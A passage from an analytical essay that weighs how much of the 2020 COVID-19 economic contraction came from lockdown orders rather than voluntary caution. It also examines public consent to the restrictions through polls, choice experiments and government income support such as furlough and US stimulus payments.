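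The highest estimate for the United States comes from *The cost of the COVID-19 crisis* by Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber, published in final form in 2025. They surveyed households in January and April 2020 and analyzed about 6,000 of them. Living under a lockdown made a person 2.8 percentage points less likely to have a job. Employment in the survey had fallen by 5 points, so they attribute nearly 60 percent of the fall to lockdowns. They also estimate that lockdowns reduced household spending by about 27 percent.

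To keep fear from distorting the result, the study used the date of each county's first confirmed case. About three quarters of counties that locked down had fewer than ten cases at the time. If one case was enough to prompt an order but not enough to frighten residents, chance differences in when the first case appeared would cause differences in lockdowns unrelated to fear. Phone data partly support this: visits to shops, restaurants and similar places fell roughly ten times as much after a lockdown as after a first case.

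But the paper's equation has a serious weakness. As printed, it includes a term for each person and another for the local infection rate, but none for changes that affected the whole country between January and April. No county had a lockdown in January, so the lockdown variable rises over the same months in which the whole country became frightened, and its estimated effect can include the effect of that fear. The spending results suggest that this happened. On the paper's logarithmic scale, the estimated effect of a lockdown is 31.3 points, while the total fall in spending between the two surveys was 31.0. That would mean private caution caused almost none of the fall, which is hard to believe when Swedes cut their spending by a quarter without a lockdown.

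Coibion and colleagues argue that their estimate of 60 percent is, if anything, too low, because longer lockdowns would have put more firms out of business. That may be true of the later damage, but the estimate is more likely to be too high for the spring of 2020.

### What border comparisons leave out

The border method has the opposite problem. It removes everything that affected both sides of a border equally, including anything a government caused.

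Comparing the two sides of a state border removes the effect of national news, such as the president's declaration of a national emergency on 13 March, which people in Illinois and Iowa heard at the same moment. It can also remove part of a local order's own effect, because the order can work as a signal. If Illinois tells its residents to stay at home, people across the river in Davenport may conclude that the danger is worse than they had thought and stop going out as well. Visits would then fall on both sides because of the order, and the comparison would miss that shared fall. Goolsbee and Syverson checked that shoppers weren't crossing borders to avoid the orders, but that check doesn't rule out fear spreading across them.

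Whether this signal should count as an effect of law depends on the question. A woman in Davenport, Iowa, who stays at home because Illinois's restrictions alarmed her is reacting to government action, but nobody has forced her to do anything. Her choice counts as an effect of law when we ask what caused the recession, but as private caution when we ask what people put up with under compulsion.

School closures are harder to dismiss, because parents had no choice about them. If schools had closed on both sides of a border, the comparison treats a father who stopped going out because his children were at home as privately cautious. Some regions of northern Italy closed their schools two weeks before the national lockdown, and phone data show that women's movement fell further behind men's as soon as the schools closed. But *Japan's voluntary lockdown* cites a US study that found no statistically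 significant difference in new unemployment claims between states that had closed their schools and states that hadn't yet. That study covers only the first weeks and doesn't measure how many parents kept their jobs but worked less.

Stay-at-home orders also tended to come last. Most countries first restricted international travel, then schools, public events and workplaces. Caselli and colleagues point out that the last measure will seem to have little effect if the earlier ones have already emptied the streets. The 7 percentage points in the US study are therefore the effect of one kind of order, not of all the restrictions together.

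Counting these omissions would raise law's share above the 7 points in 60. Nobody has a good estimate of how far, because almost nowhere faced a serious outbreak without restrictions. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* has the same problem in its computer simulation of the first wave. In the simulation, fear reduces demand in customer-facing industries by 14 percent at the peak, but according to the paper, that figure also includes some of the effect of restrictions.

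### Where and when law did more

The effect of a lockdown order depends on how frightened people already are. Caselli and colleagues found that lockdowns reduced movement more in places with few cases than in places with many. They also found that movement fell sharply in regions with few infections when their countries locked down nationally because of severe outbreaks elsewhere, although people in those regions had less reason to be afraid.

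Australia, New Zealand and China fit this pattern. New Zealand's government told people to stay at home in late March 2020, before anyone in the country had died of Covid-19. Residents of Melbourne spent nearly four months under a second set of stay-at-home orders that year, while most of Australia had very few cases. China restricted movement far beyond Wuhan, the city where the outbreak began. These governments were trying to stop the virus from spreading at all. When they succeeded, people had less reason to stay home by choice, so the restrictions probably account for more of the lost activity. That is an inference from the general pattern, and it doesn't give a percentage for any of the three countries.

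Caution also accounted for a larger part of the fall in movement in rich countries than in poor ones. People in rich countries could more easily work from home, live off savings or claim benefits. *Economic shocks, health, and social protection* reports an extreme example from a survey in South Africa. Among people who had stopped working but expected to go back within four weeks, 89 percent said the lockdown was the reason, and fewer than 1 percent named Covid-19. Many of them may have been afraid of the virus, but they couldn't afford to act on that fear.

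The answer also depends on the industry. Caselli and colleagues found that job advertisements in restaurants, hotels and personal care began to fall before governments issued stay-at-home orders, while those in manufacturing fell at around the same time as the orders. Factory workers don't meet customers, so customers' fear contributed less to the fall in manufacturing. Goolsbee and Syverson studied only businesses that customers visit, where caution should matter most.

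Law can also account for a growing share of the loss over time without becoming stricter. The effect of an order on US shops stayed at around 8 percent throughout 2020, but the total loss shrank as people went out again. Eight points are about an eighth of a 60-point fall and two fifths of a 20-point fall.

In 2020, a stay-at-home order in a frightened city mostly forbade things people had already stopped doing, so obeying it required little extra sacrifice. Orders in places with few cases were a harder test of public tolerance, because people there gave up things they still wanted to do.

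### Fear for oneself and concern for others

People who stayed at home without being told to may have been protecting themselves, their families or strangers. If they were protecting only themselves, their caution shows how much they would give up for their own safety, but not whether they would make sacrifices for a common good.

Much of the evidence fits the view that people stayed away to protect themselves. In the United States, the busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost more than 70 percent of their visits, while the quietest fifth lost about 45 percent. People were still shopping, but they avoided crowds. They also cut back more where local deaths were higher, and taken at face value, that relationship could explain about half of the total fall in visits. Aum and colleagues mention a British survey in which almost half of respondents said safety was the most important thing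 in deciding where to shop.

None of this rules out concern for others. A man who is afraid of infecting his elderly mother will also avoid crowded shops, and he'll be more careful when deaths are rising nearby. Age is a better test of motive, because the risk from Covid-19 rose steeply with age. Selfish caution should therefore increase with age, while there is no particular reason to expect concern for strangers to do so. Andersen and colleagues found that the fall in spending was strongly related to health risk, as we would expect if people were protecting themselves.

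But they also found that people at low risk cut back significantly on spending that exposed them to the virus, even where no law required it. Young Swedes had little to fear for themselves, so some of them may have been thinking of other people. They may also have been following official advice or overestimating their own risk. In a survey experiment that Coibion and colleagues cite, Americans vastly overestimated both how deadly and how contagious the virus was. Young people who made the same mistake could have stayed at home purely to protect themselves.

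The more direct evidence for altruism concerns communities. Caselli and colleagues suggest that countries with more social capital, meaning trust and a habit of cooperation, may have needed less strict lockdowns because people there took more care not to infect others. They also cite research linking social capital to compliance with distancing measures. This makes it plausible that people acted partly out of concern for others, but places with more social capital also tend to differ in other ways, such as how much people trust official advice.

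Altruism isn't needed to explain the size of the loss, since people in the epidemic model of Eichenbaum and his co-authors cut back by a similar amount while caring only about their own health. That doesn't prove real people were selfish, because a model with some altruism could produce the same result. Phone and bank records show what people did but not why. People who had recovered from Covid-19 and believed they were immune would provide better evidence. If they kept avoiding crowds, they were probably doing it for other people's sake.

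On present evidence, people were probably cautious mainly to protect themselves. Concern for others also played a part, but nobody has measured its effect well. People who consider only their own risk take fewer precautions than would be best for society as a whole, which is one reason to have laws.

### Dividing the 4 percent

These estimates can be applied to the US loss of about 4 percent of GDP, or $3,400 per person. The calculation multiplies the loss by law's share:

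| Source of the estimate | Law's share of the fall | Part of the 4 percent due to law | Per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee and Syverson, visits to US businesses | 12% (7 of 60 points) | 0.5% of GDP | $400 |
| Andersen and colleagues, Danish spending | 14% (4 of 29 points) | 0.6% of GDP | $470 |
| Caselli and colleagues, movement in many countries | about 50% | 2% of GDP | $1,700 |
| Coibion and colleagues, US employment | about 60% | 2.4% of GDP | $2,000 |

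The numbers are only illustrative, because none of the four shares comes from GDP data. Caselli and colleagues compared GDP across countries and found larger shortfalls under stricter lockdowns, but their roughly even split comes from data on movement. Data on shop visits leave out most of the economy, including factories, construction sites and offices whose staff were working from home. Someone who goes to the supermarket half as often but buys twice as much each time hasn't reduced GDP. The shares also come from the spring, when the loss was deepest, whereas the 4 percent covers the whole year. In later months, law's share could have been higher where orders were still in force and people were less afraid, or close to zero where orders had ended.

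Even the first row is approximate, because its two percentages have different bases. The 60 is a percentage of the visits a shop had before the pandemic, and the 7 is a percentage of the visits it would still have had without the order. Putting both on the log scale of the original equation attributes about 8 percent of the fall to the orders, or 0.3 percent of GDP. Border comparisons also omit effects that would raise the estimate, probably by more than this correction lowers it. For the United States, a range of 0.5 to 2 percent of GDP seems reasonable for the effect of the orders, with more confidence in the lower half.

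Whatever share of the 4 percent contraction came from law, the rest wasn't all income that people chose to give up for safety. It also included the wages of restaurant and hotel workers who lost their jobs because of other people's caution, exports that foreigners stopped buying, and work that sick people couldn't do.

The part of the contraction caused by law also brought different kinds of loss to different people. *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19* describes the effect of lockdowns on consumers as forced saving. A family that couldn't go on holiday still had the money and could spend it later, but the hotel had permanently lost the booking.

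Jones's proposal to spend $100 billion a year on AI safety would cost about $300 per American. Even the $400 in the first row is more than one year of that cost, though Americans bore the $400 only once.

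## Whether the public agreed to the restrictions

Legal orders probably cost the United States between 0.5 and 2 percent of GDP in 2020. We can't tell from phone and bank records whether Americans thought the orders were worth that cost.

The public can agree to a restriction by obeying it, accepting it or wanting it. People obey it if they do what it requires, perhaps only to avoid a fine. They accept it if they think the government had the right to impose it, even if they would have decided differently. They want it if they would vote for it knowing what they would have to give up. Polls usually measure something between accepting and wanting, and pollsters rarely tell respondents what they would have to give up.

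### Polls during the lockdowns

Boris Johnson, then the British prime minister, announced the first national lockdown on 23 March 2020. In a poll the next day by the company YouGov, 93 percent of Britons supported the new measures. When England entered its third national lockdown in January 2021, people knew from experience what a lockdown was like, and more than three quarters of the public were still in favor, according to YouGov.

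In April 2020 KFF, a health research organization, asked Americans whether strict shelter-in-place measures were worth it to protect people and limit the spread of the virus, or were an unnecessary burden on people and the economy and did more harm than good. Eighty percent said the measures were worth it, including 94 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans.

Gallup measured something closer to obedience by asking Americans how likely they would be to stay home for a month if health officials recommended it because of a serious local outbreak. In the spring, 67 percent said "very likely". By the start of November, as the winter wave was building, only 49 percent did. So approval of lockdowns and readiness to go through another one may not rise and fall together, though the British and American questions differ too much for a direct comparison.

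High approval can also hide serious doubts. *The limitations of polling data in understanding public support* (Foad, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 212 people in the UK twice, six months apart. Most of them supported most of the measures, but they also thought the measures had significant side effects, many of which they considered unacceptable when weighed against the benefits.

Foad and colleagues also found that people judged the threat from Covid-19 by how drastic the government's response was. This makes some of the support circular, because closing schools persuades people that the virus is dangerous enough to justify closing them. The sample is small, but the finding fits the possibility that stay-at-home orders frightened people on both sides of a state border. A poll taken the day after a lockdown begins may therefore partly measure the effect of the announcement.

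### What the Dutch would pay to avoid a death

A choice experiment comes closer to measuring what people would give up for an outcome. Researchers ask people to choose between packages of outcomes, vary what is in the packages, and use the choices to estimate how much weight people give each outcome.

Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, surveyed 1,009 adults in the Netherlands on 22 April 2020, about five weeks into the Dutch lockdown. Each adult made nine choices between two strategies for ending the lockdown. The strategies differed in the number of deaths (from 8,000 to 18,500), lasting physical and mental injuries, children who fell behind at school, and households with a long-term loss of income. They also differed in the pressure on health workers and in a one-off "corona tax" of €1,000 to €5,500 per household.

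The simplest version of their model gives each strategy a score:

score = −0.572 × deaths (in tens of thousands) − 0.196 × tax (in thousands of euros) − the other harms, each with its own weight

The larger the gap between two scores, the more likely people are to choose the better one. Dividing the first weight by the second gives 2.9, so people judged 10,000 more deaths to be as bad as about €2,900 more tax per household. The Netherlands has about eight million households, so the total is around €23 billion, roughly 3 percent of a year's Dutch GDP, or €2.3 million for each death avoided.

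In the earlier calculation for the United States, the loss of 2020 came to $2.3 million per death averted if people's precautions removed half of the risk. The Dutch figure was worth about $2.5 million at the time, so by this measure a loss like this one was close to what people said they would pay.

To avoid one death, the average Dutch respondent would also accept 18 more children with lasting educational disadvantages, or 77 more households losing over 15 percent of their income for more than three years. But respondents disagreed a good deal. About a fifth gave great weight to taxes and no detectable weight to deaths. About half cared mainly about deaths and pressure on the health system, and the rest, who tended to be highly educated, took all the effects into account.

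Chorus and colleagues were surprised that older people were over-represented in the group that ignored deaths, since they had the most to fear from the virus. Their estimates suggest that the main difference was between people under 26, who were rarely in this group, and everyone else. People aged 26 to 35 were about as likely to belong to it as people over 75. Either way, willingness to make sacrifices for safety did not rise with age, though it should have if people had chosen only to protect themselves.

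The experiment described every strategy by its consequences and never mentioned what the government would forbid, so participants who hated being told to stay at home had no way to show it.

*Trade-offs during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Portuguese experiment with 2,191 responses, did include the restrictions themselves. It estimates that people would accept a strict lockdown instead of a mild one to avoid about 24 deaths a day in the first half of 2021, or roughly 4,300 over the six months. They would give up 30 percent of their income instead of 10 percent to avoid about 47 deaths a day, or roughly 8,500 over the same period. By these estimates, the loss of freedom was about half as bad as losing a fifth of one's income, a heavy loss that GDP does not measure.

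By contrast, an experiment in Italy, reported in Belle and Cantarelli's *Your money, your life, or your freedom* (2022), found that adults preferred saving income to saving lives, and that this preference grew with the losses at stake. The length of the restrictions made little difference to their choices once the experiment accounted for income and deaths. Italy had suffered one of Europe's worst first waves, so it isn't obvious why Italians would care less about deaths than the Dutch or the Portuguese. The trade-offs people say they would accept evidently depend a lot on how researchers set up the choices, so no single one of these numbers deserves much confidence.

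### American trade-offs

Reed, Gonzalez and Johnson reported the largest American experiment of the period in *Willingness to Accept Trade-Offs Among COVID-19 Cases, Social-Distancing Restrictions, and Economic Impact*. They surveyed 5,953 adults from all 50 states between 8 and 20 May 2020, when governors were starting to lift restrictions. Each person made ten choices, each between two scenarios. The scenarios measured safety by the share of Americans who would catch the virus by the end of the year, which ranged from 2 to 20 percent. They also varied the date when nonessential businesses would reopen, the share of households in poverty, and the number of years until the economy recovered.

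The respondents fell into four groups with quite different priorities:

| Share of respondents | What mattered most to them | What they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Few infections | Almost no extra infections, whatever the economic gain |
| 26% | Keeping nonessential businesses closed until October | Infections up 5.9 percentage points to stop poverty rising by 4 points |
| 25% | A quick economic recovery | Infections up about 16 points to recover in two years instead of three |
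| 13% | Reopening businesses immediately | A 25 percent infection risk to reopen in May instead of July |

The last figure is an extrapolation, because it goes beyond the range shown to respondents. But the table suggests that determined opposition to business closures was fairly rare in May 2020. Even the people who cared most about economic recovery didn't much care when hairdressers and gyms reopened.

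The second group is odd because its members wanted businesses to stay closed even when the number of infections was the same. Low-income, non-white and salaried respondents were more likely to be in it. Reed and colleagues suggest that salaried workers had less to lose from closures, that poorer people couldn't afford restaurants and salons anyway, and that some people were hoping for a vaccine or treatment. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent consent came from people who expected the losses to fall on others.

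Respondents' willingness to accept more infections is also hard to interpret. Sixteen percent of Americans is about 53 million people. If one in 200 of them died, there would be about 265,000 deaths, a very large number to accept for recovering a year sooner. But respondents saw a percentage of people infected, and some may have assumed they could avoid the virus themselves.

### Thirty thousand advisers

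Soon after the first Dutch experiment, a team at the same university asked the public for advice on actual policy. In *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) put people in the position of a minister deciding which restrictions to relax between 20 May and 20 July 2020. A panel of 3,358 adults, chosen to match the population by age and sex, took part between 29 April and 4 May, as did 26,293 volunteers.

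The eight options included reopening restaurants and bars, reopening "contact professions" such as hairdressing, allowing visitors in nursing homes, and lifting every restriction in the northern provinces, which had few infections. Participants could recommend any number of options, or none, as long as the total pressure on the health system rose by no more than 50 percent. They saw estimates of each option's effects on deaths, injuries and household incomes, and the researchers varied these estimates from person to person.

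Most participants wanted some relaxation but stopped well short of the limit. The panel's choices would have raised pressure on hospitals by 28 percent on average, and the volunteers' by 32 percent. The difference suggests that people who wanted to reopen were more eager to take part, a bias that could affect any open consultation.

Reopening contact professions was the most popular option in both samples. Only 20 percent of the panel recommended reopening restaurants, bars and entertainment, while 45 percent opposed it. The government started with contact professions on 6 May, although Mouter and colleagues don't know whether their results influenced the decision.

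Participants gave as much weight to preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as to preventing 168 among people over 70. The estimate of 168 is imprecise, and it falls to about 148 after adjusting for participants' age, sex and education. Still, participants gave elderly victims much more weight than they would have if they had counted remaining years of life.

People's preferences partly followed their own interests. Well-educated men with high incomes were the keenest to reopen. Older people on low incomes who thought the virus could make them seriously ill were more cautious. People aged 19 to 25 were keener than others to let young people meet and to reopen bars, while people over 65 were keener to allow nursing home visits.

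Participants rejected unequal treatment most firmly. Lifting restrictions only in the north, or only for people with immunity, got little support. Some experts had recommended the northern plan because the few outbreaks there would be easy to trace. Many participants thought it would be impossible to enforce, and many thought it would divide the country. They were willing to bear restrictions if others had to bear them too. This is quite different from ordinary caution, because a cautious person in Amsterdam has no reason to object if shops reopen in Groningen, as long as nobody brings the virus back.

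Forty percent of the study's participants said that being consulted made it easier to accept the government's final decision, but only 18 percent said it would make them more likely to follow the rules. Many who recommended allowing visits between family members said the change wouldn't affect them because they were already breaking the ban.

### Giving up rights

The broadest evidence on the restrictions themselves comes from *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2023), for which Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. In their main question, they asked people how far they agreed, from 0 to 10, that in such a crisis they would "sacrifice my own rights and freedoms" to protect everyone's health and well-being. They counted anyone who answered 6 or more as willing.

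At the start of the pandemic, an average of 77 percent of respondents were willing to accept restrictions. The share was about 61 percent in the United States, higher in Britain and most of western Europe, 83 percent in China and 42 percent in Japan. Willingness fell from March until mid-June, as deaths declined and people worried less about their health.

People were less willing to sacrifice rights when asked about specific measures. Alsan and colleagues asked a smaller sample of about 13,000 people how many of every 100 Covid-19 deaths a measure would have to prevent before they would support it. Among those who had received no extra information about the virus, the average answer was 49 for letting the government track the phones of infected people and 55 for tracking everyone's. People can sincerely agree to sacrifice rights for society but support a particular measure only if it would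 prevent about half of deaths.

Fear made people much more willing to give up their own rights. The researchers showed a random half of respondents outside China how quickly a virus can spread and overwhelm hospitals. From this experiment, they estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in health worries, a fairly large increase, made people 16 percentage points more likely to give up rights. When they used local surges in deaths instead, they estimated an effect of 10.5 points. These worries include concern for elderly neighbors and the health system, so they aren't purely selfish.

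People in the bottom quarter of incomes were 14 points less likely to give up rights than those in the top quarter, and people without a degree were 7 points less likely than graduates. In the United States, Black respondents were 8 points less willing than white respondents, even though Covid-19 had hit Black communities especially hard. Alsan and colleagues connect this to Black Americans' long struggle for those rights. Low-paid workers had also lost far more jobs than high-paid workers, so some of the people the restrictions hurt most were among the least willing to accept them.

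### Would people really pay?

Nobody in these experiments paid any money. People often say they would pay more than they do when the money is real, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) compared stated with actual payments across 28 studies. The median stated value was 1.35 times the actual one, and in some studies the gap was many times larger. Dividing the Dutch €2.3 million by 1.35 would give about €1.7 million per death. That is only a rough guide, because few of those studies concerned anything as serious as a pandemic.

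The Covid experiments in particular may overstate people's willingness to make sacrifices. The corona tax was due in 2023 and might never have been imposed. It is also embarrassing to tell a researcher, even anonymously, that €3,000 matters more to you than thousands of deaths. Embarrassment could inflate answers to the civil liberties question too, since its wording appeals to the good of society.

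Both Dutch teams told participants, truthfully, that officials would see the results, because people tend to answer more carefully when they think their answers will have consequences. Chorus and colleagues also cite a Swiss study that compared a survey experiment on immigration with the results of real referendums and found that a well-designed experiment could recover the weights voters gave to different considerations. The study shows that such surveys can rank people's priorities, but it is weaker evidence about sums of money, because those voters weren't paying a tax.

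Chorus and colleagues are reassured that their €2.3 million is close to the €2.6 million that the Dutch road authority uses and to a median of €2.8 million from an OECD review. Figures from real purchases would be a better check. The OECD review collected studies that asked people hypothetical questions, so all of these figures could be too high for the same reason.

Alsan and colleagues checked their questions against behavior in a separate sample, where people's answers matched their choices about donating to civil liberties groups and promoting petitions against lockdowns and vaccine mandates. The researchers funded the $1,000 donation, so it cost respondents nothing. This shows that people meant what they said about rights, but not how much they would have paid.

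The worry is weaker for the restrictions than for the taxes, because respondents knew from experience what they were approving. By late April 2020, the Dutch respondents who agreed to prolong their lockdown had lived under it for weeks. The Britons who supported a third lockdown in January 2021 had lived through earlier ones. Expressing approval still required no sacrifice from either group.

### Whether voters rewarded lockdowns

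Support for a government is another sign of consent, because people who resent an order can turn against whoever issued it. *Covid-19 lockdowns* (Blais, Bol and colleagues, 2020) compared people surveyed before their country locked down with people surveyed afterwards. The survey covered 15 western European countries between 2 March and 3 April 2020, according to King's College London's *Paper reveals impact of Covid-19 on trust in governments*. Lockdowns raised the share of people who intended to vote for the leader's party by about 4 percent, and trust in government and satisfaction with democracy by about 2 percent. Blais and colleagues concluded that people understood why the restrictions were necessary and rewarded governments for imposing them, at least in the short term.

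But infections were rising at the same time, and frightened people often rally behind their leaders. This rally effect also follows wars and terrorist attacks, when there may be no restrictions to approve of. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Schraff, 2021) tested the two explanations with a Dutch household survey from March 2020. Trust was already rising before the lockdown, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the lockdown's effect. Schraff attributes the increase to the growing number of cases, which he thinks made people anxious and less inclined to judge institutions critically.

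A related Dutch study, Hegewald and Schraff's *Who rallies around the flag?*, supports him. It followed the same people before and during the first wave and found that the rally was especially strong among older people, who were in the most danger. If fear caused the rise in trust, trust should fall as the fear fades. In Germany, trust surged in the first year and later fell considerably, according to the University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust*. So the early rise in support is weak evidence that people endorsed the lockdowns, though it shows that lockdowns didn't provoke an immediate backlash.

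Some governments that imposed strict rules later won elections easily. New Zealand's Labour Party won 50 percent of the vote in October 2020, up from 37 percent three years earlier. In Western Australia, where the state government had closed the border to the rest of the country, Labor won 53 of 59 seats in the lower house in March 2021. Both places had kept the virus almost entirely out, and life there was fairly normal by the time people voted, so voters may have been rewarding that result more than the restrictions.

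France offers a closer comparison, because it postponed the second round of its local elections until June 2020 and eased its lockdown more slowly in some areas than in others. Tommaso Giommoni and Gabriel Loumeau found in *Lockdown and Voting Behaviour* (2022) that incumbents did better where the lockdown had been stricter. The incumbents were mostly mayors, though, and the national government had set the rules.

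Politicians seem to have doubted that voters would reward them for imposing restrictions. Alsan and colleagues cite Massimo Pulejo and Pablo Querubín, who found that leaders eligible for re-election imposed milder restrictions as their elections drew closer. These leaders may have misjudged the public, or understood that voters who approve of a lockdown can still punish a government for the recession.

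### The partisan divide in the United States

American party loyalties affected behavior as well as opinions. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2020) used phone location data to show that counties that voted for Donald Trump in 2016 reduced their movement and visits 14 percent less between March and May 2020 than counties that voted for Hillary Clinton.

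The experiment by Reed and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the explanation that Republicans value safety less. Party predicted which group a respondent belonged to better than any other characteristic, but Democrats and Republicans resembled each other more than either resembled independents. About 44 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans were in the group that would accept almost no extra infections, compared with 27 percent of independents.

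Everyone in the experiment learned how many infections each scenario would bring. Outside it, people had to estimate this themselves, and Democrats and Republicans heard different things from politicians and the news. Reed and colleagues suggest that the parties disagreed mostly about whether restrictions would work, and less about how much safety was worth. Alsan and colleagues found a larger difference in values. Democrats were more willing than Republicans to give up rights at every level of worry about health, though the gap was smaller among the people who were most worried.

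### Concern for others

If people had supported the restrictions only to protect themselves, those in most danger should have been the most willing to accept them. The evidence that they were is mixed. Chorus and colleagues asked respondents how likely they or a relative were to catch the virus, become seriously ill, go to hospital or die. None of the answers predicted how respondents weighed deaths against other harms. Foad and colleagues also found that people did not base their support for restrictions on the threat to themselves or those close to them. But the Dutch participants who felt most at risk were among the most cautious about reopening, and Alsan and colleagues found that worry made people more willing to give up rights.

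Some choices are hard to explain by self-interest. Of the people who recommended letting nursing homes admit visitors, 71 percent expected no effect on their own lives. Young adults in the first Dutch experiment were in little danger, but they would accept more economic harm to prevent a death than most older people would. Young Swedes similarly cut back on spending that carried a risk of infection, though they weren't ordered to.

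The evidence suggests that most people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States accepted the restrictions of spring 2020, and that many wanted them partly for other people's sake. Records of shop visits alone would understate this collective willingness. Governments therefore did not simply impose the part of the economic loss caused by law on an unwilling public.

How much people would have paid is far less certain. The Dutch figure of 3 percent of GDP to save 10,000 lives is the clearest estimate of what people would pay collectively, but it comes from a hypothetical tax, and the Italian results contradict it. People also agreed to the restrictions while they could see others dying, and many expected to keep their salaries. Their answers are better evidence that a frightened public will accept shared restrictions than that it will pay any particular amount.

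## What sustained consent and what wore it down

Most people who supported the lockdowns of spring 2020 did not have to accept the full hardship, because governments replaced much of the income lost to the closures and few people expected to be living under restrictions a year later. How the public responded as the money ran out and the restrictions continued is a better guide to how much it would tolerate than that early support.

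### Who paid for the lost output

American output fell by 2.1 percent in 2020, but households' disposable income (what they have left after taxes, including government benefits) rose by about 6 percent after inflation, according to the US national accounts. The average American therefore did not feel the $3,400 loss in output as a loss of income, at least not that year.

The federal government made up for lost income. Under the CARES Act it sent $1,200 to most adults and $500 for each child, so a typical couple with two children received $3,400. Two more rounds followed, in the winter of 2020–21 and the spring of 2021, and the three together cost around $800 billion. Disposable income rose sharply in April 2020 when the first payments arrived, fell gradually as support ran out, and rose sharply again with the later rounds. In April 2020 households saved about a third of their disposable income,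 partly because there was little to spend it on.

Congress also added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from April until late July. Lawmakers chose that figure because it would raise the average benefit to roughly the average wage, but a flat sum replaces a larger share of a low wage than of a high one. Suppose a state replaces half of a worker's wages, up to $500 a week. A cook who earned $500 a week would get $250 from the state and $600 from Congress, or 170 percent of her old pay. An engineer who earned $1,600 would get $1,100, or 69 percent.

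Many more people were in the cook's position than in the engineer's. In *US unemployment insurance replacement rates during the pandemic*, Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020) applied each state's rules to data on workers' earnings and found that 76 percent of eligible workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. The median worker could receive 145 percent of their former pay. Allowing for taxes and the loss of job benefits such as health insurance lowers these figures to 69 and 134 percent. These are the amounts people were entitled to, and many waited weeks for overwhelmed state offices to pay them. Still, for most of the Americans who lost their jobs that spring and qualified for benefits, being out of work temporarily raised their income. A supermarket cashier who kept working could earn less than one who had been laid off, and she ran a greater risk of catching the virus.

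Britain paid employers to keep people on. Under the Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme, usually called furlough, the government covered up to 80 percent of the wages of employees who had no work to do. It supported 11.7 million jobs at a cost of £70 billion, according to *The Coronavirus Job Retention Scheme final evaluation*, or about £6,000 per job. Grants to self-employed people brought the total to £97 billion. BNN Bloomberg put the cost of the government's whole response at more than £370 billion, or about £5,500 per person.

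The government announced furlough on 20 March 2020, three days before the lockdown. When 93 percent of Britons backed the lockdown in YouGov's poll, they already knew the state would pay most of the wages of people who couldn't work, so nobody knows how many would have backed it without furlough.

### Whether a subsidized sacrifice measures tolerance

A waiter who earned £1,500 a month before his restaurant closed would have received £1,200 on furlough. If he told a pollster that he supported the closure, he was accepting the loss of £300 a month and of his normal life. The government borrowed the other £1,200, and taxpayers will bear that cost for years.

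Governments borrowed far more than their countries lost in output. US federal debt held by the public rose from about 79 percent of GDP to about 100 percent in one fiscal year. The Government Accountability Office estimates that Congress eventually provided about $4.6 trillion in pandemic relief, or nearly $14,000 per American, around four times the output lost per person in 2020. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the relief was spread over several years and paid for vaccines and schools as well as lost wages, and most of it moved money from taxpayers to households without using up anything the country produced. Even so, the 4 percent of GDP lost is a poor guide to what a government may have to spend to keep public support.

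Some of the cost also came as inflation. By the summer of 2022, US prices were rising by 9 percent a year. The relief payments contributed to this, although economists disagree about how much.

Measuring what society as a whole was willing to pay would require asking people like the waiter as taxpayers too. The Dutch experiment did this with a hypothetical corona tax. In a March 2025 YouGov survey of 1,134 US adults, 65 percent thought sending money directly to citizens had been the right decision. But it is easy to approve of having received a check, so this result is weak evidence of how people would have answered if the question had mentioned the cost to them in taxes.

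People who were paid to stay at home still consented in a sense. The payments spread the cost of safety over everyone, and most voters went along with that. The experience of 2020 is therefore reasonable evidence that the public will accept a costly restriction when the state shares out the cost, but much weaker evidence that it will accept one when those who lose out must bear the losses themselves.

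The experience of self-isolation suggests that people find restrictions harder to follow when they don't have enough money. Britain told infected people and their close contacts to stay at home for up to two weeks. Many of them had only statutory sick pay of about £96 a week, so a cleaner who supported the rule could still be unable to afford to follow it. In its November 2026 report on testing and contact tracing, the public inquiry into Britain's handling of the pandemic found that too little financial and practical support had made it harder for people to comply with the isolation rules, according to Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. This is a judgment, not an experimental result, but it concerns what people did and not only what they told pollsters.

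### Losses that money did not cover

Some people received help they didn't need. British firms whose income had held steady or grown, and which would not have closed or laid anyone off, claimed £1.5 billion in furlough money for 354,000 jobs. Self-employed people whose turnover had risen, even without counting the grants, received £3.5 billion, nearly a fifth of the money paid in the first three rounds. The National Audit Office, which examines public spending, thinks that introducing clear tests of financial need earlier could have given better value. From July 2021, applicants had to declare that they had lost business, which saved up to £2.5 billion. However, the looser early rules got money to people sooner than a scheme that checked every claim would have.

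Wage subsidies couldn't replace other losses, and no scheme covered them. Half of Americans told YouGov in 2025 that the pandemic had kept them from attending an important life event, such as a wedding or a funeral. Young people had the least to fear from the virus, but half of adults under 30 said the pandemic had disrupted their education, compared with 17 percent of older adults, and 38 percent reported mental health problems because of it, compared with 28 percent of older adults.

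Many adults came to think that the country had neglected children in particular, who had no vote or union to press their case. In a May 2022 Pew Research Center survey of more than 10,000 Americans, 62 percent thought the response had given too little priority to schoolchildren's educational needs, while 31 percent thought the priority had been about right.

Polls don't clearly show that people most resented the losses nobody compensated. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 60 percent of Americans thought closing schools had been right, but only 47 percent thought so about closing nonessential businesses, although the government had spent heavily on helping firms and their workers. Perhaps the payments didn't satisfy business owners, or perhaps people doubted that closing shops had prevented many infections.

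### Whether people grew tired

In March 2020 some British officials feared that people would tire of restrictions that began too soon, and this became one of the arguments for waiting. It was never clear who had come up with the idea of "behavioral fatigue" or what evidence supported it. Researchers have since studied the question and found that fatigue was real but changed people's behavior less than the officials had feared.

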